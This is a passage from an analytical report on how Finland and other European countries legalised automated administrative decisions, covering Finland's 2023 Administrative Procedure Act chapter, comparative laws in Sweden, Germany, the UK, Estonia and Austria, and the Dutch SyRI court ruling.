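The Ministry of Justice appointed a working group in January 2021 to prepare a general law. The group's report, *Julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskeva lainsäädäntö* (Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2022), proposed a new chapter 8b in the Administrative Procedure Act. A second group, under the Ministry of Finance, worked on rules for documentation and control.

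The drafters sent authorities a questionnaire asking whether the proposed rules would cover the systems they already used. Kela replied in *APT vaikutustenarviointi* (2022) that the rules mainly covered its rule-based automation. It added that the planned right of review fitted its existing processes and that it had found no need for major changes to its own legislation. The Chancellor had been less sure of this the year before. The government proposed amending the Land Code specifically so that the National Land Survey, which registers property, could continue making automated decisions.

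The drafters considered several other kinds of law:

- A wider law would also have covered the preparation of cases and practical services. Authorities found the draft unclear and had trouble telling which of their activities it covered.
- A general permission without special conditions might have allowed statistical methods and machine learning. The drafters thought that the Constitutional Law Committee would find it too vague.
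- A narrower law could have listed the types of case that authorities might automate. The drafters objected that parliament would then have to amend the list whenever an authority needed to automate something else.
- A general law could have required a further statute for each field. This would have been more precise but would have needed a great deal of legislation.

Because the fixed list was rejected, the law that parliament passed lets an authority add new rule-based systems without asking parliament, as long as they meet the general conditions. Learned systems need a new law. The drafters did not include a planned return to manual decisions among their options, and discussed it only as a cost that the law would avoid.

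Consultation led to further changes. The ministries received 65 statements on a first memorandum in 2020, 70 on draft provisions in 2021 and 100 on the full draft bill in 2022. After the last round, the government removed an explicit ban on imposing punitive sanctions automatically. It reasoned that the general conditions already prevented automatic sanctions of this kind other than formulaic ones, such as a fee whose grounds and amount the law fixes exactly.

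Kela objected to applying the new rules to automation already in use. The government applied them anyway, but extended the deadline for existing systems to meet the review requirement from 12 months to 18.

### What parliament changed

The bill went to the Administration Committee, which reported in *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp* after receiving the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp*. According to the minutes, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 171/2022 vp* (2023), the plenary approved the Administration Committee's wording at the first reading on 20 February 2023, with no speeches on the bill. The lack of speeches is weak evidence of indifference, since Finnish MPs do most of their detailed work on bills in committee.

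Parliament made at least two significant changes to the government's bill, as a comparison with the adopted text (*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*) shows. The bill would have allowed automation if the authority had assessed in advance that a case needed no individual judgment. Parliament removed the reference to the authority's assessment, so whether a case needs individual judgment now seems to be a legal question on which an overseer or court can disagree with the authority.

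The other change weakened outside control. The government had wanted the Information Management Board, a state body that supervises how authorities handle data, to assess authorities' decisions to introduce automation. The board would have had the right to obtain information and carry out inspections for this purpose. The adopted amendments contain no such provision, so most of the new controls depend on authorities checking themselves.

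### The rules in force since May 2023

The law took effect on 1 May 2023. It permits automation but does not require it. An authority may let a computer decide a case if nothing in the case requires individual judgment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, a tax official may consider a taxpayer's reasons for claiming a deduction and enter the conclusion, and the computer then calculates and issues the assessment. The rules still apply if an official approves a computer's decision without examining it.

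The computer must follow processing rules, which the law defines as rules a person has drawn up in advance to direct automated processing. The law does not mention machine learning, but the government explained that this definition excludes techniques based on probability instead of rules, including AI that learns.

This requirement still allows authorities to automate decisions under a vaguely worded law if they identify a type of case that they always decide in the same way. The government's examples include motor insurance, where the legislation leaves much to interpretation but some types of claim have a settled outcome. An authority can also set an income threshold and, in certain situations, treat any income above it as meeting a legal condition. People exercise judgment once, when they write the rule, and the computer then applies it to every similar case.

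The authority must tell the person affected that a computer made the decision and where to find its deployment decision, the formal document in which it approves the system for use. Under the general law, a computer cannot decide a request for free review. An automated decision need not carry a right to free review if it grants what the person asked for and the request does not concern anyone else.

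Before starting a system, the authority must record how the system's rules avoid discrimination and how it will establish the facts, hear the person concerned and give reasons. It must also test the system and publish the deployment decision on its website. Once the system is running, the authority must monitor the quality of decisions, correct errors without delay and name the people responsible for this work. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules were used to decide a particular case and where a person took part.

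Systems already running had to meet one set of conditions immediately and most of the others by the end of October 2024.

| Requirement | When it applied to existing systems |
|---|---|
| Use pre-written rules, and automate only where no individual judgment remains | Immediately |
| Offer free review, and have a person decide the request | After 18 months |
| Tell people that a computer made the decision | Within 18 months |
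| Approve documentation of the processing rules | Within 18 months |
| Make a deployment decision in order to continue | Within 18 months |
| Monitor quality, name responsible officials and publish information | After 18 months |

The law used a limited form of grandfathering, which means exempting existing systems from new rules or giving them longer to comply. It gave the old systems extra time but no permanent exemption. It also required a new deployment decision for their continued use, so an authority could no longer keep a system running by doing nothing.

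The new duties could be expensive for small systems. The State Treasury expected costs of about €2.8 million in 2024, and the bill listed two groups of insurance cases for it, totalling at most 42,500 a year. That is at least €65 per case, compared with about four cents per decision at the Tax Administration. The Treasury may also have counted other projects, but an authority with few cases has to spread the cost of documentation and testing over fewer decisions.

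The Tax Administration, the largest user of automation, also got its own rules. The government (2022) drafted a separate tax and customs bill while the general one was still in preparation. The bill was meant to let the Tax Administration automate sanctions, requests for review and some other matters, which the proposed general rules would not have allowed. The general conditions on individual judgment would still apply. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers report, the tax and customs rules are a special law, so they take precedence over the general law where the two differ. A person challenging an automated tax decision may therefore have less protection than the general law suggests.

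### Whose views the drafters heard

Terhi Esko, a researcher with a background in sociology, and the legal scholar Riikka Koulu studied how participants in the lawmaking imagined digital administration. According to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, they went through all the statements submitted while the ministries were drafting the general law. They interpreted these statements to find shared pictures of a desirable future, which researchers in this field call imaginaries, and did not measure how any particular system performed.

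In *Imaginaries of better administration*, Esko and Koulu (2023) identified four such visions: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible administration. Judging by the names, three have close counterparts in the statute, which requires authorities to explain their systems, check them and name the people responsible. The adaptive vision resembles the request many respondents made for rules that would not depend on a particular technology.

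Esko and Koulu argue that the participants saw digital administration from the authorities' side and treated technology as unproblematic. The authorities' immediate need was to legitimise the automation they already had. Citizens' perspective was missing, and citizens appeared in the statements mainly as people the authorities make decisions about.

The researchers noticed a contradiction in relying on citizens to spot mistakes and complain when nobody really expected them to understand the technology. The right to free review is of little use to someone who cannot tell that a decision is wrong. The final law partly addresses this by requiring authorities to look for errors themselves, but people may still find it hard to judge whether an authority has done so properly.

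The researchers also found hardly any critical discussion of the project. The government summarised plenty of criticism from the same consultations, but most of it was about how much regulation the authorities and companies would face. Respondents complained about costs, unclear definitions and excessive detail. The association of Finnish municipalities thought the proposed rules on liability went too far, and insurers and pension companies did not want the information management rules to cover them. Few people seem to have asked whether the state should automate the decisions in the first place.

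Written consultations attract organisations that have staff to answer them, so citizens could have had objections even though they are absent from the statements. The drafters therefore had little evidence about what ordinary people wanted. A survey or interviews with benefit applicants could have produced different objections.

Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu concluded in 2024 that the law had legitimised the status quo. This agrees with the study of the statements but does not independently confirm it, because Koulu co-wrote both. In the same Nordic Council of Ministers report, the project's leader, Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, singled out Finland as far ahead in dealing with liability for automated decisions. The two judgments are compatible, because the law preserved the practice while adding new obligations.

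### What the documents can show about cause

The documents clearly show that automation came before general legislation, and officials were open about this. Two weeks after parliament approved the text, Vainio and Helin (2023) said at an information event, in *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, that authorities such as the Tax Administration and Kela had long been automating decisions without such legislation.

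The government also wrote that the law would make it possible to maintain the current degree of automation and avoid the cost of replacing it with human work. This leaves little doubt about the law's purpose, but it doesn't prove that the systems would have disappeared without it.

The years after November 2019 suggest that the authorities could tolerate a finding of illegality for quite a long time. Courts put little pressure on them. Contributors from several countries to the Nordic Council of Ministers report observed that courts were largely absent from the oversight of digital administration and that ombudsmen led it. A court-ordered shutdown is therefore a less plausible alternative to the law. But the overseers knew that the ministries were working on legislation, and they might have been less patient if the government had refused to act.

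Legal doubt held back new projects. The government reported that several state agencies had stopped developing their operations through automation because they could not be sure which requirements would apply. This is the most direct evidence in the record that the law had an effect. Existing systems kept running despite the doubt, so the statute probably did more to restart investment than to keep old software in use, as theories of path dependence would suggest.

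That evidence has weaknesses, though. The government had an interest in showing that uncertainty was harmful, and it did not say in that passage how many projects had stopped. Agencies may also have blamed the law for delays with other causes, such as a lack of money.

The statute has made a better test possible because authorities must now publish their current deployment decisions. Decisions for older systems must also state when the system started, if the authority knows. Researchers could compare how many systems authorities introduced before 2019, during the years of doubt and after the law. A fall followed by a recovery would support the government's account. Comparing these systems with projects in which software only assists officials would help separate the effect of the law from that of changes in budgets or technology.

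### Whether the exclusion of machine learning is holding

Kela says on its website that it does not use machine learning or statistical modelling for automated decisions. It automates only cases it regards as completely indisputable, such as ending a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died. In each automated decision, Kela tells the customer that a computer made it and where to get more information, as the new law requires.

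This fits the statute but is only weak evidence that the statute caused it, because Kela described its automation as mainly rule-based in January 2022, before the government submitted the bill.

Machine learning can also spread in uses the rule doesn't cover, because the exclusion applies only when the computer makes the final decision. An authority may still use a learned system to sort messages, gather information or draft a decision that an official then properly examines. Kela was already experimenting with AI to classify customers' messages when the government wrote the bill. Such tools can influence outcomes if busy officials tend to accept their suggestions.

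At the Tax Administration, any return that the software doesn't select for an official gets an automated decision. The government treated the rules for selecting cases as part of the automated process. Using a learned model to select returns for officials would therefore probably conflict with the law, because the model would also determine which returns get automated decisions.

Advice services have separate rules. Parliament allowed authorities to use chatbots if users are told that they are communicating with a machine and are offered contact with a human employee. The chatbot must not produce an official decision, and the authority must have checked in advance that the content of its advice is appropriate. An authority can check a fixed set of answers, but this is much harder when a language model composes a new answer each time, so the condition could restrict the use of language models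 even though it does not refer to them.

Some respondents had welcomed the exclusion of AI as suitable for a first stage of regulation, while others wanted a technology-neutral law from the start. By November 2022, before parliament had passed the general law, officials were assessing what further rules public authorities would need for AI. The exclusion therefore looks more like a provisional limit than a permanent decision against using learned systems.

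EU law now supports the same boundary between rule-based and learned systems. In negotiations on the AI Act, Finland wanted the definition of AI to leave out rule-based systems. A recital in the adopted act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules defined by people. Finnish processing rules fit that description closely. A Finnish authority that replaced its written rules with a learned system would therefore need new national legislation and would also have to comply with the AI Act. This gives authorities an extra reason to keep rule-based systems, even if a learned one would be somewhat more accurate.

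Authorities could still stretch the definition without any amendment. An authority might use machine learning to find a useful threshold and then have an official write it into the processing rules. The resulting system would apply a fixed rule, but the official might not be able to explain why the threshold was right. If someone checks compliance, the duty to show that each rule has an acceptable legal basis should prevent the worst cases.

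### Whether the overseers' objections changed

Besides the missing legal basis, the overseers had raised concerns about good administration and officials' liability. The general law partly addresses these concerns by requiring authorities to name responsible people and document their rules, but it cannot guarantee that the rules are correct.

Before the law passed, the Chancellor had begun to turn his attention to the oversight of automated administration, which he also discussed in his statement for the committee hearing, *Hallintovaliokunnan asiantuntijakuuleminen 15.11.2022* (2022). Once a legal basis is in place, an overseer has to ask whether an authority tested its rules properly or corrected a known error quickly enough. Answering these questions requires more technical knowledge than finding that a statute is missing.

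Parliament has not set up its own formal process for following this up, and it did not ask for a report when it adopted the law. The government reports each year on what it has done about parliament's requests. The latest report, *Regeringens årsberättelse 2025 Bilaga 3* (2026), has no heading on automated decisions among the matters from the Administration Committee. The government did promise in the bill to monitor whether the law met its aims once authorities had experience with it. For now, much of the work of finding faults falls to the authorities themselves, the overseers and people who ask for a review.

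## How other countries legalised automation, and what followed

Finland's law sets detailed conditions and covers only rule-based systems. Sweden legalised automated decisions with one word in a general act, Germany requires a further legal provision for each field, and the United Kingdom lets a computer make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf. Despite these differences, later changes have so far mostly widened what authorities may automate, and no parliament in the table has repealed its permission. This suggests that the form of a statute does not decide what happens next.

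| Law | What ran before | What it permits | What it bars | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: Administrative Procedure Act, section 28 (in force 2018) | Automated decisions at national agencies | Automated decisions in general | No particular type of case or software | Widened in 2022, when municipalities and regions gained the same power |
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a (2017) | Notices produced by computer, with an official formally responsible | Full automation where another legal provision allows it | Decisions involving discretion | Sectoral rules have added uses, such as vehicle registration |
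| Germany: Fiscal Code, section 155(4) (2017) | Tax assessment with software support | Fully automated tax assessment | Cases that give a reason for an official to step in | Still in force |
| UK: Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Partly automated benefit administration | Decisions by a computer for which an officer is responsible | Benefits outside the acts it lists | Widened as parliament added new benefits to the list |
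| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A general restriction inherited from EU law | Most automated decisions, with safeguards | Most decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions | Itself a widening of the earlier rule |
| Estonia: Administrative Procedure Act, new section 7¹ (passed 2026) | Automated decisions in several fields | Automated decisions in general | Discretionary decisions, unless a special law allows them | None yet |

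### Sweden's one-word permission

Section 28 of the Swedish act allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. National agencies had started automating decisions before the act. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) mentions research, published in the year the act took effect, on partly and fully automated decisions about driving licence permits in Sweden. The act mainly made clear that an agency didn't need a separate statute for each system.

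Lawyers can disagree about whether one word in Section 28 is enough, because the section contains none of the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. The usual defence is that the rest of Swedish administrative law supplies them, since people have a right to reasons and an appeal however the agency made the decision. That defence works reasonably well for remedies after a decision, but less well for rules that assume an official has thought about the case beforehand, which was the Finnish overseers' concern.

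Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act permitted automated decisions, but the Act gives way where another act conflicts with it. The Local Government Act did conflict, because it allowed a committee of elected politicians to delegate decisions only to one of its members or to an employee, not to software. Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, nevertheless automated decisions on social assistance. In 2021 a government inquiry proposed changing the law, and parliament allowed municipalities and regions to automate decisions from July 2022.

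Even the most open permission in the table needed a further legal change after four years, because the obstacle was in a different act. This fits Bell's argument that legal change depends on how many parts of the law rely on the old approach. Swedish authorities twice used automation before the law allowed it, first nationally and then locally, and parliament responded both times by permitting it.

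### Germany's two-step permission

Germany's section 35a looks much stricter. It lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means the law lets the authority choose between outcomes. A margin of judgement means courts accept the authority's assessment of whether a vague condition is met, as they often do with examination marks.

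German offices had used computers for decades by then. The older rules already let them omit the signature, and sometimes the reasons, from notices produced with automatic equipment. But these rules were written for decisions that an official was still responsible for, and section 35a was the first general rule for decisions made without an official.

In practice the two-step rule is weaker than it looks. The second provision can be a regulation, so parliament need not vote on each use. Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so a later act for a particular field can depart from it, even by allowing automated discretionary decisions, and the more specific act would normally prevail. The rule is still useful because it forces somebody to decide openly that a field is suitable for automation.

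The 2016 reform that created section 35a also gave the tax offices, the largest user of automation, their own rule in the Fiscal Code, so they did not have to wait for a second step. They may assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated field on the return. The offices may use risk management software to select returns for checking, but officials must also check a sufficient number chosen at random.

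The random sample is a good safeguard because it can reveal errors in returns that the software classed as harmless, which officials would miss if they saw only the cases it selected. A free-text field lets a person leave the automated process without waiting for a wrong decision and then challenging it, but this depends on people knowing that their circumstances are unusual.

The same reform added a third rule, for social security, which resembles the tax rule more than section 35a. An authority may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but it must consider relevant facts that the automatic process would miss. Automation is most attractive for large numbers of similar decisions, which tax and benefits produce. Germany's strict general rule therefore applies mainly to other areas and does not represent the country's whole approach.

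### The UK's computer as the minister's agent

British ministers cannot personally decide millions of benefit claims, and courts have long accepted that a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's. Because a computer is not a civil servant, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allowed computers to make decisions that fall to the minister, provided an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

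The administration of some British social security schemes was already partly automated by 1991, according to an account by Margetts that Roehl cites. The 1998 act also moved benefit decisions from independent adjudication officers to the minister. Section 2 was a small part of that reorganisation.

The section applies to a list of acts, which parliament has lengthened as it created new benefits. It added pension credit in 2002, employment and support allowance in 2007, and universal credit and personal independence payment in 2012. Each addition made more decisions eligible for automation, although the legislation was about the benefit and extended the computer clause as a technical consequence. This is probably the clearest case of path dependence in the comparison, because to leave a new benefit off the list, someone would have had to argue for treating it differently from all the others.

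Section 2 doesn't exclude discretion or machine learning. When parliament passed it, the obvious use was a program that calculated entitlement from fixed rules. If the department used a learned system to decide claims, its lawyers could argue that this too was a computer for whose operation an officer was responsible. Relying on section 2 in this way would be policy drift, and the department would still have to satisfy the rest of administrative law, which requires decisions to be rational and fair whether a person or a computer makes them.

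Tax law gave certain powers to "an officer" of the tax authority, but computers issued notices and penalties in bulk. Some taxpayers argued that these were invalid because no officer had made the decision. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provided that the authority could do these things itself, including by computer. Parliament made the section apply as if it had always been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on the point by March 2020. This legalised past decisions as well as future ones, and it ended the legal objection without anyone having to show that the penalties were fair.

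After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated systems. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts that restriction for most of these decisions. An organisation must instead tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An automated decision based on such data needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation. Deciding disability benefit claims requires health data, so the 1998 permission remains useful to the department even under the looser regime.

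The 2025 act also lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. The government could define it strictly, so that the safeguards cover decisions that officials merely approve, or loosely enough to exclude them. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but that takes less time than passing a new act, so the scope of the British rules is now easier to change than that of the Finnish rules.

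### Estonia and Austria in 2026

Estonia first authorised automation separately in particular fields. Its Taxation Act, for instance, lets the tax authority issue decisions without an official's direct involvement. The government then proposed a general law, but the first bill lapsed when the term of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, ended in 2023. The Riigikogu passed the second bill on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions (Riigikogu, *Protokoll nr 110*, 2026). In its account of the sitting, it said that several fields were already using automated procedures without an explicit framework to define their limits, and described the new law as technology-neutral.

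The committee mainly argued about which decisions need a human. Under the government's original bill, an authority would have needed a special law to automate any decision that involved discretion or an undefined legal concept, which is a term that someone has to interpret, such as "good reason" or "reasonable time". Justice ministry officials came to see this as too restrictive, because such terms could block automation even where it was feasible. According to committee minutes from the Riigikogu (2026), members voted 6 to 0, with one abstention, to keep the special-law requirement for discretion only. The conservative party Isamaa proposed banning automation for both kinds of decision and lost by 6 votes to 1.

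The ministry's argument is fair for terms with a settled interpretation, which an authority can turn into fixed rules, as in Finland. But an applicant with a reason nobody anticipated needs a person to consider it. The Estonian law gives people the right to contact a person acting for the authority and to be heard, and the authority must tell them about this right. This helps such applicants if the contact happens before the decision.

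Software already in use also affected the argument over drafting. Judges in the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber were concerned about proving when a decision was made, and wanted each automated decision to carry an electronic seal, which certifies which authority issued a document and when. Much of the reply they got was about how the database works. A ministry official said that decisions now exist first as database entries. A vehicle tax decision, for example, counts as valid once it is in the register, and the system adds a seal only when someone downloads the document. A colleague said that adding seals automatically could require considerable development, but that nobody had assessed the effect in detail.

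The University of Tartu's law faculty objected more broadly, telling the ministry in *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule* that the bill's explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to effects on fundamental rights. The faculty apologised for replying late, explaining that the consultation had fallen during end-of-year exams.

Austria took the largest single step. Its General Administrative Procedure Act had required a person to approve every decision. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the lower house voted on 23 September 2026 to let authorities issue written decisions entirely automatically, using either fixed rules or AI. The three governing parties voted for the bill, and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it. The upper house still had to approve it, but observers regarded that as a formality. Alexander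 Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of suitable decisions.

The bill also covers payments that people receive without applying for them. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the government's explanatory notes cite family allowance and employees' tax assessments as models, since Austria already handles both without an application. These schemes ran under their own legislation, so the bill does more than legalise unlawful systems. It extends an approach that worked in two fields where the state already held most of the necessary data. It is unclear whether the approach will work as well for subsidies, where the state may know much less about the applicant.

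### Limits on cases and limits on software

These laws can restrict the type of case that may be automated, usually through a rule about discretion, and the type of software that may be used. Finland restricts both. Germany's general rule and Estonia's new law restrict only the type of case. Austria's bill expressly includes AI, and Sweden's section 28 restricts neither cases nor software.

Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) note in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* that an automated system in Germany is allowed to learn from data and change over time as long as it is not used for discretionary decisions. They think this may make decisions less predictable.

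Even when the law leaves no discretion, a learned system could still establish the facts. If a rule grants a refund for a certain kind of expense, for example, the system could read the receipt and classify the expense. The legal rule is fixed, but the system can still get the receipt wrong. A ban on automated discretion therefore does little to keep machine learning out of administration, and a legislature that wants to keep it out has to mention the software explicitly.

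This difference gives the best chance to see whether a statute affects which technology authorities use. If Finland's exclusion of learned systems has an effect, German, Estonian and Austrian authorities should use such systems in final decisions noticeably more often than Finnish ones over the next few years. If all four countries stay with rule-based software, the exclusion probably had little effect of its own. It is too early to tell, since two of the laws date from 2026.

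Some early evidence from Hungary suggests that legal permission alone doesn't lead to wide use of automation. Mäntylä and colleagues report that Hungarian legislators promote automated decisions and that the law allows them under certain conditions, but authorities make only modest use of AI. In decisions about individual people, customers can use an AI-supported service only to get official certificates, such as proof of good conduct, from self-service terminals. The researchers put this down to caution among both legislators and the people who develop the services.

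### Why the changes go the same way

Three later changes in the table altered the scope of an existing rule, and all three widened it: Sweden's in 2022, the additions to the British benefits list, and the British data act of 2025. This isn't strong statistical evidence, because if widening and narrowing were equally likely and the changes were independent, all three would widen the scope one time in eight.

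The pattern has a plausible explanation, though. An authority that wants to automate a task soon finds out which provision prevents it, and can complain to a ministry. The people who might prefer a narrower law are scattered, and most of them never learn which section authorised the decision they received. In Estonia, ministry officials attended the committee and proposed amendments, while the law professors sent their comments in late. Pierson's account of politics would predict a similar pattern.

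But widening a permission doesn't prove that the first law locked it in. Parliaments might extend a permission for good reasons, such as that the first systems worked and few people complained. To show that the early statute caused the later one, a researcher would need evidence that legislators considered a narrower law and rejected it because of the systems or expectations the first law had created. The British additions come closest, because the list made inclusion the normal course, but even there nobody seems to have wanted an alternative.

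Courts can also narrow the permission to automate. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that authorities may not use independent AI systems without human control, and that whoever is responsible must be able to explain the process to the person affected. A court can do this without a parliamentary majority or a request from an authority. Countries with strong constitutional review may therefore behave differently from the UK, where courts can't strike down an act of parliament.

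The form of the statute seems to affect how legal permission to automate widens more than whether it widens. Sweden had to amend a second act, Germany adds provisions field by field, and Britain extends a list. A new German provision is explicitly about automation, so opponents have something to object to. A new entry on the British list is easy to miss in an act about disability benefits, and under Sweden's rule a national agency can automate something new without any legislation. The German form is better for anyone who wants repeated public decisions about automation, even if the outcome is often the same.

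### A small and connected group of countries

These countries are a poor sample for testing general claims. They are wealthy European states with good registers and well-established courts, and all of them, including the UK before it left the EU, have been subject to the same EU data protection rules. A common trend could come from Article 22, the state of the software market, or fashions in public management, and a comparison this small can't separate these causes. It also leaves out countries such as the Netherlands and Australia, where prominent systems had to stop.

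The countries also learn from one another. In March 2026, a specialist at Finland's justice ministry wrote to its Estonian counterpart with questions about the automation bill (Meritähti, 2026). The Finnish ministry was studying the legal conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, up to the final decision, and comparing the rules in several European countries. If Finland later drops its exclusion of machine learning, that might be partly because Estonia and Austria did without one, so it would be a mistake to count Finland as a third country that reached the same conclusion independently.

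Shared traditions do not explain the differences very well. Sweden and Finland have similar legal cultures, but Sweden made only minor changes to its administrative law while Finland wrote detailed restrictions. Finland and Hungary have less in common, yet both developed detailed safeguards. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that EU influence matters more than the historical divisions. Sweden and Finland are a useful comparison because they are alike in many ways apart from the statute. Both had highly automated administrations before legislating and still do, which suggests that the length of the legal permission made little difference to whether the old systems survived.

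### Whether budgets and software explain more than law

A sceptic could argue that this attention to statutes is misplaced, because authorities automate when the software is good enough and they need to save money, and parliaments amend the law afterwards. Denmark's experience supports this view. Automated decisions spread there in taxation, student grants and public pensions without a general permission like Sweden's. The act on student grants provided for electronic applications and decisions but did not make clear that a computer would make the decisions.

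Danish officials also had reasons to automate that were unrelated to a new legal permission. Roehl lists efficiency, speed and more equal treatment among the usual motives. He interviewed 43 people inside or close to Danish public administration, who thought automation could both support and undermine good administration. He concluded that the risks tend to appear by themselves once an authority automates, while managers have to work for the benefits. The study describes how insiders see their work and doesn't measure what caused automation, but a different statute would probably have changed little of what it describes.

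Governments can also fund automation at the same time as they legalise it. At the sitting where it passed the automation law, the Riigikogu approved a supplementary budget with €10.98 million for the national AI programme, Eesti.ai, whose aims include making the public sector more efficient. If Estonian authorities automate much more in 2027, the budget will be as plausible an explanation as the new law.

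The sceptic's explanation best accounts for why automation started and kept spreading, but it accounts less well for the legal limits on it. Budgets cannot explain why Finland excludes machine-learning systems and Austria does not, since both countries can buy the same software. They also don't explain why British taxpayers could challenge penalties until parliament changed the law. The argument that software comes first applies mainly to systems that already exist, as the stalled projects in Finland suggest.

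Sweden allows a proper test of how much legal permission increases automation. Between 2018 and 2022, national agencies had clear permission to automate decisions and municipalities did not, although both had access to the same suppliers. In a made-up example, municipalities fully automate 5 per cent of their routine decisions just before they gain permission in 2022 and 25 per cent three years later, while national agencies go from 60 to 70 per cent. The municipal share rises by 20 percentage points and the national share by 10, so a first estimate of the effect of permission is the 10-point difference.

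Such an estimate would have to account for differences between municipalities and agencies. Municipalities started from a much lower level, so they may have been about to catch up anyway, and many of their decisions concern social services, which are harder to automate than vehicle tax. Comparing the two groups over several years before 2022 would show whether automation was already growing faster in municipalities. Looking separately at municipalities that had bought the software before the law changed would also help. If they switched to full automation within months while the others did not, the law had been holding them back. If hardly any of them switched, the constraint was probably money, staff or the software itself.

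## Systems that were stopped, and what replaced them

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia, Poland and Austria have stopped automated systems in their benefit or employment services. A Dutch court rejected the law behind SyRI, software that searched official records for signs of benefit fraud. Australia's government abandoned Robodebt, which demanded repayment of benefits based on estimated incomes. Poland and Austria gave up programs that sorted unemployed people by their prospects of finding work.

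A government can stop an automated system by withdrawing its legal permission, switching off the software, cutting the data links that feed it, or returning the work to staff who can do it by hand. Taking one of these steps doesn't accomplish the others. Agencies may go on exchanging the same data after a court has struck down the permission, and an office may switch off a program and then find that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

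### Dutch data linking before and after the 2014 law

For about ten years, Dutch agencies linked their records to find fraud before parliament gave the method its own legal basis. In 2003 they signed an agreement to run joint investigations under a national steering group, the LSI, according to the judgment that ended SyRI (Rechtbank Den Haag, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The LSI's members now include the tax administration, the benefit agencies, the municipalities and the police.

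In Waterproof, a project that began in 2005, investigators used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Someone who claimed to live alone but used hardly any water might be living with a partner elsewhere. After the Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, the investigation service moved the data linking to a separate computing environment, known as the black box, and developed risk profiles there until 2010.

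The social affairs ministry started a project on data linking in 2011, according to an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament. The project led to a bill. Section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs cooperation between benefit agencies, gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014, and a decree added detailed rules that September.

Retrospective legalisation did not lead to wider use. Between 2008 and 2014 the agencies used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects, about three a year. From 2015 until the judgment they started only five. The new procedures may have deterred the agencies, or they may have found the tool disappointing, but legalisation did not make SyRI indispensable.

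Under the 2014 law, two or more agencies could ask the minister to run SyRI for a particular investigation. A data agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, combined their files and replaced names with codes. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, such as two people claiming benefits at different addresses while apparently living together. If the points reached a fixed threshold, analysts at the ministry's inspectorate looked at the decoded data and could issue a risk report naming a person or company as worth investigating.

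SyRI didn't make automated decisions in the sense used here, because officials still had to investigate before they could stop a benefit. That also made it easier to switch off than a system that calculates payments, since no applicant was waiting for its output.

### What the Hague court objected to

A group of civil rights organisations sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private and family life. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a fair balance between the purpose of the measure and its effect on people's privacy.

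The court accepted much of the state's case in its ruling of 5 February 2020. It agreed that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some interference with privacy, and did not think linking files or using risk profiles was unlawful in itself. Its main objection was that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew what it looked for, so the judges could not verify the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree.

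The secrecy also left people unable to defend themselves. The inspectorate didn't have to tell them it had issued a risk report about them, although it could keep the report for two years. Agencies had used SyRI only in areas they regarded as problem districts. The court saw a risk that the model would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background, and the court could not judge whether the safeguards prevented this.

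No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began, which was another weakness. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. The steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members had an interest in catching fraud.

The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It was enough for the Article 8 assessment that a report significantly affected someone's private life.

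Legalising SyRI did not protect it from this kind of challenge. The statute may even have helped the claimants, who could attack its published text without having to prove what investigators were doing with an opaque system.

The claimants got much less than they had asked for. The court declared that section 65 and the matching part of the decree had no binding effect, but it left section 64, the general power to exchange data to combat fraud, in force. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The state had to pay €3,250.51 in legal costs.

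### What ended and what continued in the Netherlands

The government decided not to appeal. In her letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the state secretary wrote that no SyRI projects were running and that nobody had asked for a new one for some time. She also conceded that SyRI had not proved its worth. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it could find no investigation that had resulted from a SyRI report in Capelle aan den IJssel, the site of one of the five projects.

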